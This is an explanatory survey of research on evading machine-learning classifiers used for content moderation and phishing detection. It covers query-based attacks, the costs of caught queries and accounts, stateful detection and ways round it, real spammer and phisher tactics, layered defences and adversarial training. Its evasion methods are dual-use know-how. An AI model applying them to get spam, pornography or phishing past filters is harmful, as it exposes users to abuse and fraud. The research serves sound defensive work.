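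Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs on three networks, with changes of up to about 13 brightness levels and a limit of 10,000 queries per photograph. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of the photographs that a network had first labelled correctly. Successful attacks took between 31 and 197 queries on average, depending on the network. On one network the median was a single query, so the initial stripes alone were often enough. These figures are dated, and the task was easy because any wrong label out of 1,000 counted as a success. An evader has to change one particular label, from "not allowed" to "allowed".

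Score-based search also exposes defences that work only by making gradients misleading. On one adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, a gradient attack with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Raze to the Ground*, ran a similar search on 100 phishing pages, using only code changes that left each page looking and working the same. Six detectors from published research, with thresholds set for 1% false positives, initially caught between 72% and 97% of the pages. After about 30 queries per page, they caught none. The attacker saw only the detectors' scores, but the team had designed the changes after studying the features that published detectors commonly use. They left tests on commercial detectors to future work.

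Few attackers outside a laboratory can count on seeing a classifier's scores. Companies that sell classification often return them, but someone whose post disappears from a social network learns at most that it was blocked.

### Search with labels only

Without a score, most changes to a blocked picture still return "blocked", and the attacker can't tell whether they helped. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the label typically changes only near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. A label-only search therefore has to stay close to that boundary.

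*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already passes, such as random noise or a harmless photograph, and moves it towards the prohibited picture. In each round, the program takes a random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the prohibited picture. If the result still passes, it takes a small step closer and checks again. If either step produces a blocked image, it undoes that step.

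The program also adjusts the size of its steps. About half of the sideways steps should pass if the boundary is roughly flat at that scale, so the program shortens its steps when far fewer do. The search ends with an image that looks like the prohibited picture but falls just on the allowed side of the boundary. On ResNet-50, the final changes were about as small as those made by gradient attacks with full access to the weights.

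Random steps waste many queries, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the waste by estimating a direction. From a point on the boundary, the program tries n small random changes r₁ to rₙ and calculates

δ = (1/n) · Σ zᵢ · rᵢ

where zᵢ is +1 if the image passes after change rᵢ and −1 if the classifier blocks it. Changes that led to a pass count as they are and the others count in reverse, so the average δ points away from the blocked region. In effect, the program estimates a gradient from yes-or-no answers. It moves the image in that direction, then back towards the prohibited picture until it reaches the boundary again, now closer to its goal.

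*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later attacks cut this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues choose a good starting direction without any queries. They report better results than earlier label-only attacks, particularly when few queries are allowed, and tested their attack on both research models and commercial services. Attacks on text can take far fewer queries than attacks on images. In the fact-checking study, for example, a language model had at most 10 label-only queries per claim.

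### Caught queries cost more

Most of this research counts every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues object that a platform doesn't treat them equally, because an upload that passes attracts no attention, while one that the classifier catches can lead to a suspended account. They propose a different measure:

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (caught queries × cost of being caught)

They then ran the existing label-only attacks on ResNet-50 and counted the queries that returned the label the attacker was trying to avoid. The table gives medians for reaching a change of a fixed size. The first four rows limit the total change to the picture, and the last two limit the change to each pixel value (8 levels out of 255).

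| Attack | Share caught | Caught queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump, limit per pixel | 50% | 1,789 | 3,591 |
| RayS, limit per pixel | 74% | 244 | 328 |

RayS needs the fewest queries by far, but the classifier catches about three quarters of them.

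The "eggs" in the title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Label-only attacks solve the same puzzle each time they look for the boundary between a version that passes and one that doesn't. Suppose 10,000 small steps separate the two. Testing the midpoint and halving the gap each time takes about 14 queries, of which the classifier catches about half. Starting from the passing version and moving one step at a time can take up to 10,000 queries, but only one is caught. Moving 100 steps at a time, then one at a time, takes at most about 200 queries and two catches.

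Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt the attacks around this trade-off and tried RayS on a commercial detector of explicit images, using 200 pictures. The original version needed 225 queries, 172 of which were caught, while the rebuilt version needed 311, with 79 caught. The original is better by the usual measure, total queries, but it would get its user into trouble more than twice as often. Both versions changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, which is noticeable. Changes this large were needed partly because a real service accepts only whole-number pixel values, which hides the tiny differences these searches rely on.

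The tradeoff between catches and queries was much worse for attacks that limit the total change to the picture. The best rebuilt version of HopSkipJump reduced catches by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed hundreds of times as many queries. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that such attacks are worthwhile against a real platform.

To estimate how many accounts an attacker would need, they used Meta's published rules of the time, which barred an account from posting for a day after seven violations. An attacker who moves to a new account after being caught seven times would use about 25 accounts per picture with the original RayS and about 12 with the rebuilt one. These figures are calculated rather than observed, because the detector they attacked had no such penalties.

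### A hypothetical budget

Suppose a search takes 1,000 queries and the classifier catches half of them. The platform closes an account after five catches, and a new account costs 50 cents. The attacker loses 100 accounts, worth $50, to get one item through. Under the same assumptions, the original RayS attack on the commercial detector would use 35 accounts and cost $17.50 per picture, and the rebuilt one would use 16 accounts and cost $8.

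Few spam messages earn close to $50, so a spammer is better off spending the money on a method that can be reused. If the 1,000 queries produce a rewriting pattern that gets 1,000 different items through, each item costs 5 cents. EvoHarmBench's sets of instructions are patterns of this kind. The pixel changes from Square Attack or HopSkipJump work on only one picture, so the attacker must search again for the next.

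The cost is 5 cents per item only if the pattern never fails. If the classifier catches half of the 1,000 items, the attacker loses another 100 accounts, which brings the total to $100 for 500 items, or 20 cents each. A pattern's success rate on new items therefore affects the cost per item in two ways, because each failure loses a sale and uses up part of an account.

These prices leave out the attacker's own time, which can be the largest cost.

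### A phishing contest in 2021

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines a contest that shows query counts can be a poor measure of effort. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code so that the pages looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Each detector returned a probability of phishing, and a page had to score below 0.1 to evade it. For 42 days, the organisers ranked contestants on a public leaderboard, first by successful evasions and then by queries.

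Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | First entry | Last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

A complete entry had ten pages, each sent to all seven detectors, so it used 70 queries. The winners used fewer queries in total than five complete entries would. The top three teams relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work, while the fourth-place team almost certainly automated its search.

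The winners' attack used the fewest queries, about half as many as the third-placed attack, but it took the most time. The two winners finished on the last day, so they spent up to 84 person-days, while a one-person team finished in 12. Apruzzese and colleagues put the difference at eightfold, although these figures give sevenfold. Nobody recorded the hours that either team worked, so the person-day figures are only upper limits.

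The leaderboard also influenced the result. Contestants knew from day 12 that they had to beat 608 queries. The winners said they had first considered training copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw that the leader had used only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account, because that score appeared only hours before the winners entered nine pages that evaded every detector. They suspect that without the third-placed contestant's early score, neither of the two leading teams would have used so few queries.

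A phisher has no reason to spend a month reducing the number of queries unless each query is expensive, and in the contest a caught page had no consequence beyond the query it used. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reported that only three of the 88 papers they reviewed gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

### Watching for runs of similar queries

In a search by trial and error, each query is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed using this similarity to detect the search, whatever label each query receives. The system keeps each account's recent queries and bans the account when too many of them are alike. An attacker can get around this by spreading the queries over several accounts.

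*Blacklight* (2020) closed that gap by comparing each query with those from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that 120 and 121 usually become the same number, then turns many short stretches of pixels into fingerprints. If too many fingerprints match those of an earlier picture, it rejects the query. It often detected attacks after a handful of queries, while they needed thousands to succeed. Attackers who disguised their queries by randomly rotating or shifting the picture also failed, because changes large enough to avoid a match ruined the information the search needed.

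In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) showed that rejections help the attacker, because each one reveals that two queries were too similar. Their adaptive attack uses its first queries to learn roughly how different two pictures must be to avoid rejection, then makes its later queries differ by that much. Adding this method to existing attacks raised the best success rates against four stateful defences, including Blacklight, from close to 0% to almost 100%. Modified versions of the defences did little better.

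The defender can respond by counting less similar pictures as matches, but then harmless pictures match too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how much of an attack such systems can detect for a given false positive rate.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) measured the trade-off on a mix of attack queries, ordinary pictures and stills from fixed cameras. They also tested their own system, which adds a second check. Once it has at least 15 similar queries, it checks whether the classifier's scores for them follow a pattern over time. Scores for camera stills should vary without a pattern, while a search pushes them in a direction. The table shows averages over five attacks, first for small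 pictures (CIFAR-10) and then for larger photographs (ImageNet).

| System | Attack queries detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97%, 91% | 31%, 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67%, 54% | 0%, 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' system | 100%, 100% | 0%, 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false positives came from the camera stills, which made up two-sevenths of the harmless pictures in the test. That share is high, but a platform where thousands of people post the same meme has a similar problem.

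Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight, using a much simpler method than Feng's. They made small, scattered changes that barely affect the picture but alter most of its fingerprints. They report that their own system withstands Feng's attack because avoiding a match takes so much noise that the search fails.

Their system detected an attack after an average of 20 queries for the small pictures and 45 for the larger ones, early enough to stop most label-only searches over pixels, which need hundreds of queries or more. It would miss a rewriting loop that finishes within ten queries, and successive paraphrases may share too little wording for the system to match them. An evasion prepared entirely on a surrogate needs only one query to the target, so the system has no earlier attempts to compare it with.

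## What real attackers know, spend and do

In many of the evasion studies described so far, the attacker holds the classifier's weights, or at least gets a score for each query and can send thousands of queries. Many also limit the attacker to changes too small to notice, and most put a single classifier between the attacker and the audience. Fewer researchers have studied what spammers and phishers actually do and how companies run their classifiers.

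### Changes that anyone can see

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million pictures from the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo for pornographic adverts that spammers had altered to get past automatic detection. Both platforms ban pornography.

The team couldn't rely on existing detectors to find pictures that those detectors miss, so they looked for two things that an advertiser can't remove. An advert needs contact details, so their program first kept only pictures with text or a QR code. An advert must also leave some of the pornography recognisable to attract interest, so the program located each person in the picture and ran a specially trained classifier on that area alone, which excluded much of the interference in the rest of the picture. It then ran the remaining pictures through four widely used detectors,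 from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one detector missed.

This left 4,353 pictures. In a test on 500 hand-labelled pictures, half of them altered adverts, the program flagged 233, 212 of them correctly. Altered adverts are much rarer on the platforms, so a larger share of the pictures flagged there could be mistakes, although the team describes more than 4,000 of its finds as confirmed.

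| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 pictures |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the body, for example with stickers | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| A texture laid over the picture | 3.0% |
| A half-transparent picture laid over another | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because spammers combined alterations, and 816 pictures had at least three. Each detector caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the collection, and 35.6% of the pictures got past all four. The collection contains only pictures that at least one detector missed, so these are not the detectors' normal rates, and the pictures date from 2018. Still, the spammers evidently got enough pictures through with edits that any viewer would notice.

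The team also tested five of the alterations on 250 unaltered pornographic pictures. A little noise sharply lowered two detectors' scores, and more noise lowered them barely any further. Rotating a picture by a right angle had little effect, but rotating it diagonally made it much harder to detect, perhaps because the detectors' training data included few tilted pictures.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues then searched the pictures they had found for any that seemed unaltered but still evaded all four detectors, and found none. This search may have missed subtly altered pictures, because a picture made to fool one detector would probably not fool all four, and someone posting on a forum needs to get past only that forum's detector.

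A study of phishing pages had a similar result. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the logs of a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, login forms and copied designs. For the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022, they found 9,174 pages from that month that the detector could not classify confidently and the company's analysts had to check by hand. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that someone might have altered to confuse the detector.

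The other 4,500 were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a brand had changed its logo. Only about 2% of the doubtful pages showed signs of deliberate evasion, so ordinary changes on the web caused this detector far more problems than evasion did.

The tactics on the 100 pages were simple. The phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other elements on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 had no logo. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades. However, the sample includes only pages the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss any page altered well enough for the detector to pass it with high confidence.

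*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors from published research on 451,514 real phishing pages collected from July 2021 to July 2023. All seven compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. They did clearly worse on these pages than on the curated test sets their developers had used. One detector, PhishZoo, caught 78% of the phishing pages, but it also flagged 93% of harmless pages and named the right brand only 13% of the time.

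The team sorted 6,000 of the failures by hand. Some phishers had left out the login form, which broke a step that certain detectors depend on. Other pages had logos that the detectors confused with those of harmless sites. Many phishers had just removed the logo or changed its colours, and one had written "facebook" in capitals and a different typeface.

These phishers probably weren't trying to beat the seven detectors, which are research programs. Some of the changes may have been meant for commercial filters, and others may have been careless. Ji and colleagues also point out that the detectors' lists of logos go out of date when a company changes its design. Evasion therefore accounts for only some of a detector's failures.

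### Whether an altered page still deceives

A phisher needs the victim to trust the page, whereas a spammer can use an ugly picture. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether altered phishing pages fool people, using 470 participants in two groups of 235. Each person judged 15 screenshots, each showing a different well-known brand, and seven of them were genuine. The other eight were ordinary phishing pages for the first group. For the second group, four were pages altered in the laboratory and four came from the 100 evasive pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had found.

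The laboratory pages had all evaded a detector that the team trained for the purpose. Each had one of four alterations: a row of small pictures at the bottom, typing errors, a login box that showed the password, or a new background. Pages with typing errors deceived people less often than ordinary phishing pages did, although a new background changes far more of the screen. The other three kinds deceived people about as often as ordinary phishing pages. Many participants said they relied on the text.

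People spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages, which suggests that real phishers lose some victims by evading classifiers. But different phishers made the ordinary pages, which came from a collection published in 2018, so the evasive pages may have been clumsier for reasons unrelated to evasion.

The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than someone checking email at work. Altered pages may therefore deceive more people in practice than in this study. People who said they often visited a brand's website did worse on pages that imitated it, possibly because they were overconfident.

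### Weights and gradients

An attacker needs the weights of the target or a similar model to calculate a pixel change. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry about who can access their models and data. Outsiders generally either had no access or could only submit inputs and see the outputs. The respondents' knowledge of AI security made no difference to how open their systems were.

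Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often assumes attackers have more advantages than they really do, but that all six kinds of attack in their study, including evasion, are possible against some real systems. They recruited participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, and asked about AI of every kind, so their survey gives only a rough idea of how platforms protect their moderation systems.

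Some model weights are easy to get. An app that classifies pictures on the phone has to include its model, so anyone with the app can try to extract the weights. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps in which 41% of those that used machine learning did not protect their models at all.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examines AI systems with millions of users. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, had full access to the systems. They report that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the weights and settings. The paper gives no success rates, and the systems are now old.

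Evidence that criminals calculate gradients is hard to find. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The word "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six, and they found no incident that involved gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection systems, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues and includes no new search.

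This doesn't prove that no real attackers compute gradients. Evaders have no reason to publish their methods, and a finished picture or web page seldom shows how its maker chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They wrote in their conference slides that real attackers' use of gradients is something "We cannot prove (yet)."

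Gradient use may not be the right test of whether criminals use the kinds of automated attack that researchers study. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker can run much the same search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best.

### Scores, queries and accounts

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning and defences against them published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. In about two thirds of these papers, even the weakest attacker considered got a probability or some other information beyond the label. Only 20% tested a system in real use, and all of those systems gave ordinary users some direct output.

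The phishing detector in their case study is that kind of system. A phisher who wanted to test a page against it would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether the company added it to a blocklist. Each test takes one person a long time and gives at most a yes or no, and the delay makes it hard to tell which change to the page caused the result.

A classifier's scores sometimes leak. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes how the email security company Proofpoint's spam filter added data about its processing to the emails it handled. Evaders used this data to build a copy of the filter as a surrogate model.

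A real evader also has to pay for each attempt, but research has largely neglected the price. Of the 88 papers, 27% did not mention costs in any form, and only three priced an attack in money. One listed the price of a light projector, starting at a few hundred dollars. The other two priced the queries needed to copy a commercial model at a few dollars.

*Stealthy Porn* gives some idea of where spammers' resources go. The altered adverts came from 3,080 accounts on Tieba and 472 on Weibo, and 1,676 of these accounts had been hijacked from legitimate users. In one extreme case, 251 accounts posted the same picture 4,171 times under 298 posts, or about 17 times per account. One campaign used 1,325 pictures to promote at least seven mobile apps.

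Most pictures, however, appeared only once in the data, especially on Tieba, where just 5% appeared more than once. The team downloaded only recent posts, so it must have missed some copies, but the pattern fits spammers who make many versions and expect to lose some. Some spammers could also evade detection without any queries, by taking a picture that was already circulating and replacing the other advertiser's contact details with their own.

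### The systems around the classifier

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. A classifier that examines the picture is the last of four layers:

- Automation: the system looks for signs that a script, and not a person, is performing the action. This layer blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
- Access: it checks whether the account got its permission to post legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts.
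- Activity: it compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, for example how fast it posts and whom it contacts.
- Application: classifiers examine the content itself for nudity, hate speech and other prohibited material.

The layers share information. If the access layer finds an account slightly suspicious, for example, the activity layer may allow it fewer posts. A separate step then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, demand proof that the user is human, or wait. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible, and posting the same thing twice may bring two different responses. The label-only searches in the previous section assume that every answer comes from one classifier and depends only on the input, and neither assumption holds here.

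Very few people buy from any one spam post, so spammers have to publish a great many. This gives them away, because posting at that volume usually requires automation and always looks different from normal use. A spammer who posts slowly and carefully imitates an ordinary user is much harder to catch, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this takes too much effort for the little that each post earns. Facebook can tolerate missing the few who try.

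This account comes partly from inside the company, since a co-author of the paper worked at Meta, and it doesn't include figures on how much each layer catches. It also fits spammers better than other evaders. When someone uses their own long-standing account to post one altered picture or one disguised insult, the first three layers have nothing to detect, so the classifier is almost the only defense, much as it is in a laboratory test.

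Adding components can also introduce new weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues found that the vulnerabilities in the systems they examined often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate doesn't fix them. For instance, if one model fails to stop an invalid input, the models after it have to process something they were never meant to handle.

Detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands first take a screenshot of the page. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues (2026) attacked the component that takes the screenshot, which nobody had tested. They made logos appear slowly, either from top to bottom or from blurred to sharp. If the detector takes its screenshot too early, the logo is incomplete and matches nothing on the detector's list. The detector treats a page with no match as harmless, because many sites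 aren't on the list.

Of 24 earlier papers on detectors that use screenshots of web pages, only three stated when the program takes the screenshot, and all three put it at about two seconds. An average page takes 7.2 seconds to load, so even legitimate pages may be incomplete in the screenshot.

Researchers took real phishing pages that one of the detectors had caught and made 880 versions that load more slowly. When only a quarter of the logo was visible in the screenshot, two detectors went from catching every page to catching none, and a third caught 30%. A fourth, which compares the whole page, seemed to hold up, but the researchers attribute this to a quirk that an attacker could easily get around. The attack delays the logo and leaves the image classifier alone, so training the classifier on altered logos doesn't help when the logo hasn't loaded yet.

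The 247 people surveyed generally noticed something odd once parts of a page took more than three seconds to load, but they still trusted 70% of the slowed pages. All of this is laboratory work. Researchers who had worked with a security company told the team that the company has similar trouble with screenshots, but the cause may be ordinary slow pages.

### When a hardened model is worth its price

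Raff and colleagues argue that if real attackers mostly use simple tricks and have to get past several layers of defence, most organisations may be better off without a robust model, meaning one trained to resist evasion. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing.

They compare the two kinds of model with a short calculation. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of all inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same and training is free, the two models are equally good when

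z = p × A

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%, less than 0.95 percentage points below the standard model's. Few robust models come that close, and the cost of training one weakens the case further.

Much depends on the assumption that all mistakes cost the same. Raff and colleagues themselves note that a fraudulent loan can cost far more than an ordinary bad one, because the money may have gone abroad for good. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same calculation gives

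z = k × p × A / (1 − p + k × p)

If k is 10 and the other numbers are unchanged, the robust model can lose 8.7 points and still break even. The break-even loss is similar, at 9.5 points, if all mistakes cost the same but attacks make up 10% of inputs. A company that sorts its customers' holiday photographs will never come close to these numbers, but an email provider might, because spam is common and its senders keep changing it.

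Raff and colleagues also use their own judgement to rate how realistic each kind of attack is for an average company. They call evasion with full access to the model impractical, since anyone with that access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, someone who has broken into a hospital's computers to alter a scan could just change the patient's record. They rate evasion as realistic when the attacker has partial knowledge of the model or can only query it.

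Raff and colleagues make exceptions for organisations that have already lost their data to a break-in, and for products that run on customers' machines. People took apart one such product, an antivirus program, found its list of trusted content, and inserted pieces of that content into malicious files, which the program then passed as harmless. Spammers have long used a similar trick, adding words that a filter associates with legitimate mail. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable defences in the antivirus case.

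### What has become cheaper

Much of this field evidence dates from 2018 to 2023, and some attackers who seemed unrealistic then seem more plausible now. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which attacks with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, while attacks with full access succeeded 100% of the time. But in the ETH Zurich tests of May 2026, old methods and public models were enough to get altered pictures past two commercial filters.

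Access to the target's weights therefore matters less than it did. Attackers still lack the white-box access assumed in laboratory work for most commercial targets, but they can often get part of its benefit from a good surrogate.

Language models have probably made a bigger difference for text. In July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why his team did not prioritize the kinds of attacks that researchers publish. As Apruzzese and colleagues record, he argued that a criminal's main expense was building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to find, rather than calculating the change. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale.

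Berlin's point about malware also holds for spam, but the part he identified as expensive is now cheap for text. A language model can word the same offer in a thousand ways and supply some of the specialist knowledge that the leading teams in the 2021 phishing contest had to have themselves. The people who wrote the original posts used in EvoHarmBench were already disguising their messages, and the loop that rewrote those posts automated the disguising.

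Small query budgets have also become less of an obstacle to attackers. Searches that need thousands of queries per item remain impractical against a platform with layered defenses like Facebook's, because its automation layer is designed to stop them. But the fact-checking attack uses ten tries per claim, which is little more than a patient person could manage by hand.

Documented campaigns from 2026 still look simple. Evaders do sometimes want changes that recipients can't see, as the invisible character in the loan emails that Microsoft tracked and the hidden text in the gift-card emails that Barracuda counted show. But the senders made these changes with features of Unicode and email code that anyone can use, without calculating anything from a model.

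AI makes it easy to produce new wording, but not to get everything else an attack needs. The phishers still needed working links, servers and sender addresses that mail systems would accept, and a spammer with unlimited new wording still runs out of accounts.

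## Making classifiers harder to evade

Spammers run out of accounts sooner when a platform blocks more of their altered posts. The most direct way to do this is to train the classifier on altered inputs. Researchers have studied this method, called adversarial training, more than any other defence.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower the loss on the training examples. Adversarial training first alters each example to raise the loss as far as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower it again. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

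min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

As before, x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. The classifier with weights θ is f_θ, and δ is the perturbation. S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use, for example all those that change no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. The inner "max" stands for the attacker, who looks for the worst perturbation of each picture. The outer "min" stands for the developer, who looks for the weights that do best against such an attacker. In practice, training alternates between the two:

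1. The program takes a batch of training pictures.
2. It attacks each picture with gradient steps calculated from the current weights. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps of up to two levels each.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels.
4. It moves on to the next batch and calculates new perturbations, because the weights have changed.

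The five-word filter shows why this reduces accuracy. If S includes adding any polite words, the worst version of every spam contains all of them, and training pushes the weights of "meeting", "thanks" and "regards" towards zero. With those weights at zero, the padded spam scores 3.5 and stays blocked. But the score of the harmless message "Thanks, I am free on Tuesday" rises from 1.2 to 2.0, above the threshold of 1.5, so the filter blocks it too.

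The ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Larger models and more data also help, but they require still more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, using over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, to sort 32-by-32-pixel images into ten categories. It classified 74% of them correctly under attack.

They predict that accuracy would level off at about 90% if the same method were scaled up. People would probably do no better, since human participants in a small test also mislabelled about 10% of the altered pictures. Some changes of 8 levels make a thumbnail of a horse look like something else, even to people.

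### The current scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each set of pictures. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

| Pictures | Largest change to any pixel value | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Robust model, unaltered pictures | Robust model, under attack |
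|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Among pictures that the model first labelled correctly, the attacks succeed about 20%, 40% and 21% of the time. Undefended models fail almost every time. However, when Bunzel made the comparison in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so progress has either been slow on this test or moved elsewhere.

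The best ordinary models also have better designs, so comparing robust models with them exaggerates how much accuracy robust training loses. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average. The average robust model classified 46.7% of attacked images correctly. If every attack fools the ordinary model and all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is better overall only when attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs (0.085 / (0.085 + 0.467), the kind of break-even calculation that Raff and colleagues proposed).

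Malik and colleagues found that adversarial training made LLaVA, a vision-language model, worse on both ordinary and attacked pictures when it started from the standard vision encoder. The training helped only when they first replaced that encoder with one that other researchers had adversarially trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures.

### Changes that the training left out

These scores are weak evidence of how a classifier handles changes outside S, even when those changes differ only in size. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with several fast methods classified between 40% and 44% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when the limit was 8 levels, but at most 7% when it was 32. A change of 32 levels is noticeable, but that doesn't stop a spammer from using it.

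Training a classifier to resist one kind of change may not protect it against another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested a model trained to resist small changes spread over the whole picture. Several attacks that altered only 20 of a thumbnail's 1,024 pixels cut its accuracy below 15%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trained a network on pictures partly covered by geometric masks. This helped with other structural changes but not with changes of colour, similar to what Stimberg and colleagues at Google found with their image edits.

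An evader picks whichever change works, so a classifier's lowest score matters more than its average. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports a 23.5-point gap between the average and worst-case scores of leading models on CIFAR-10 across several kinds of change. Talluri also cites a 2023 benchmark of 16 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

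### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against small changes to a picture, whereas adversarial training gives none because someone may find a better attack. In randomised smoothing, a program makes thousands of copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. An attacker's small change shifts every copy by the same amount, but the noise is much larger than the shift, so most of the altered copies could also have come from adding noise to the original picture. The attacker's change can therefore shift the vote by only a limited amount.

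Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far in 2019. With two labels, the vote can't change as long as the total change to the picture is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the winning label's share of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's pixel values.

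Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 9,100 of 10,000 copies of a prohibited picture get the label "not allowed". The program uses a cautious estimate of 0.90 instead of 0.91 to allow for chance in the sample. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, so R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. A total change of 0.16 could lower the share of "not allowed" labels to 74% at worst, and a change of 0.32 could lower it to 50%, a tie. The classifier may still catch the picture after a larger change, but this is not guaranteed.

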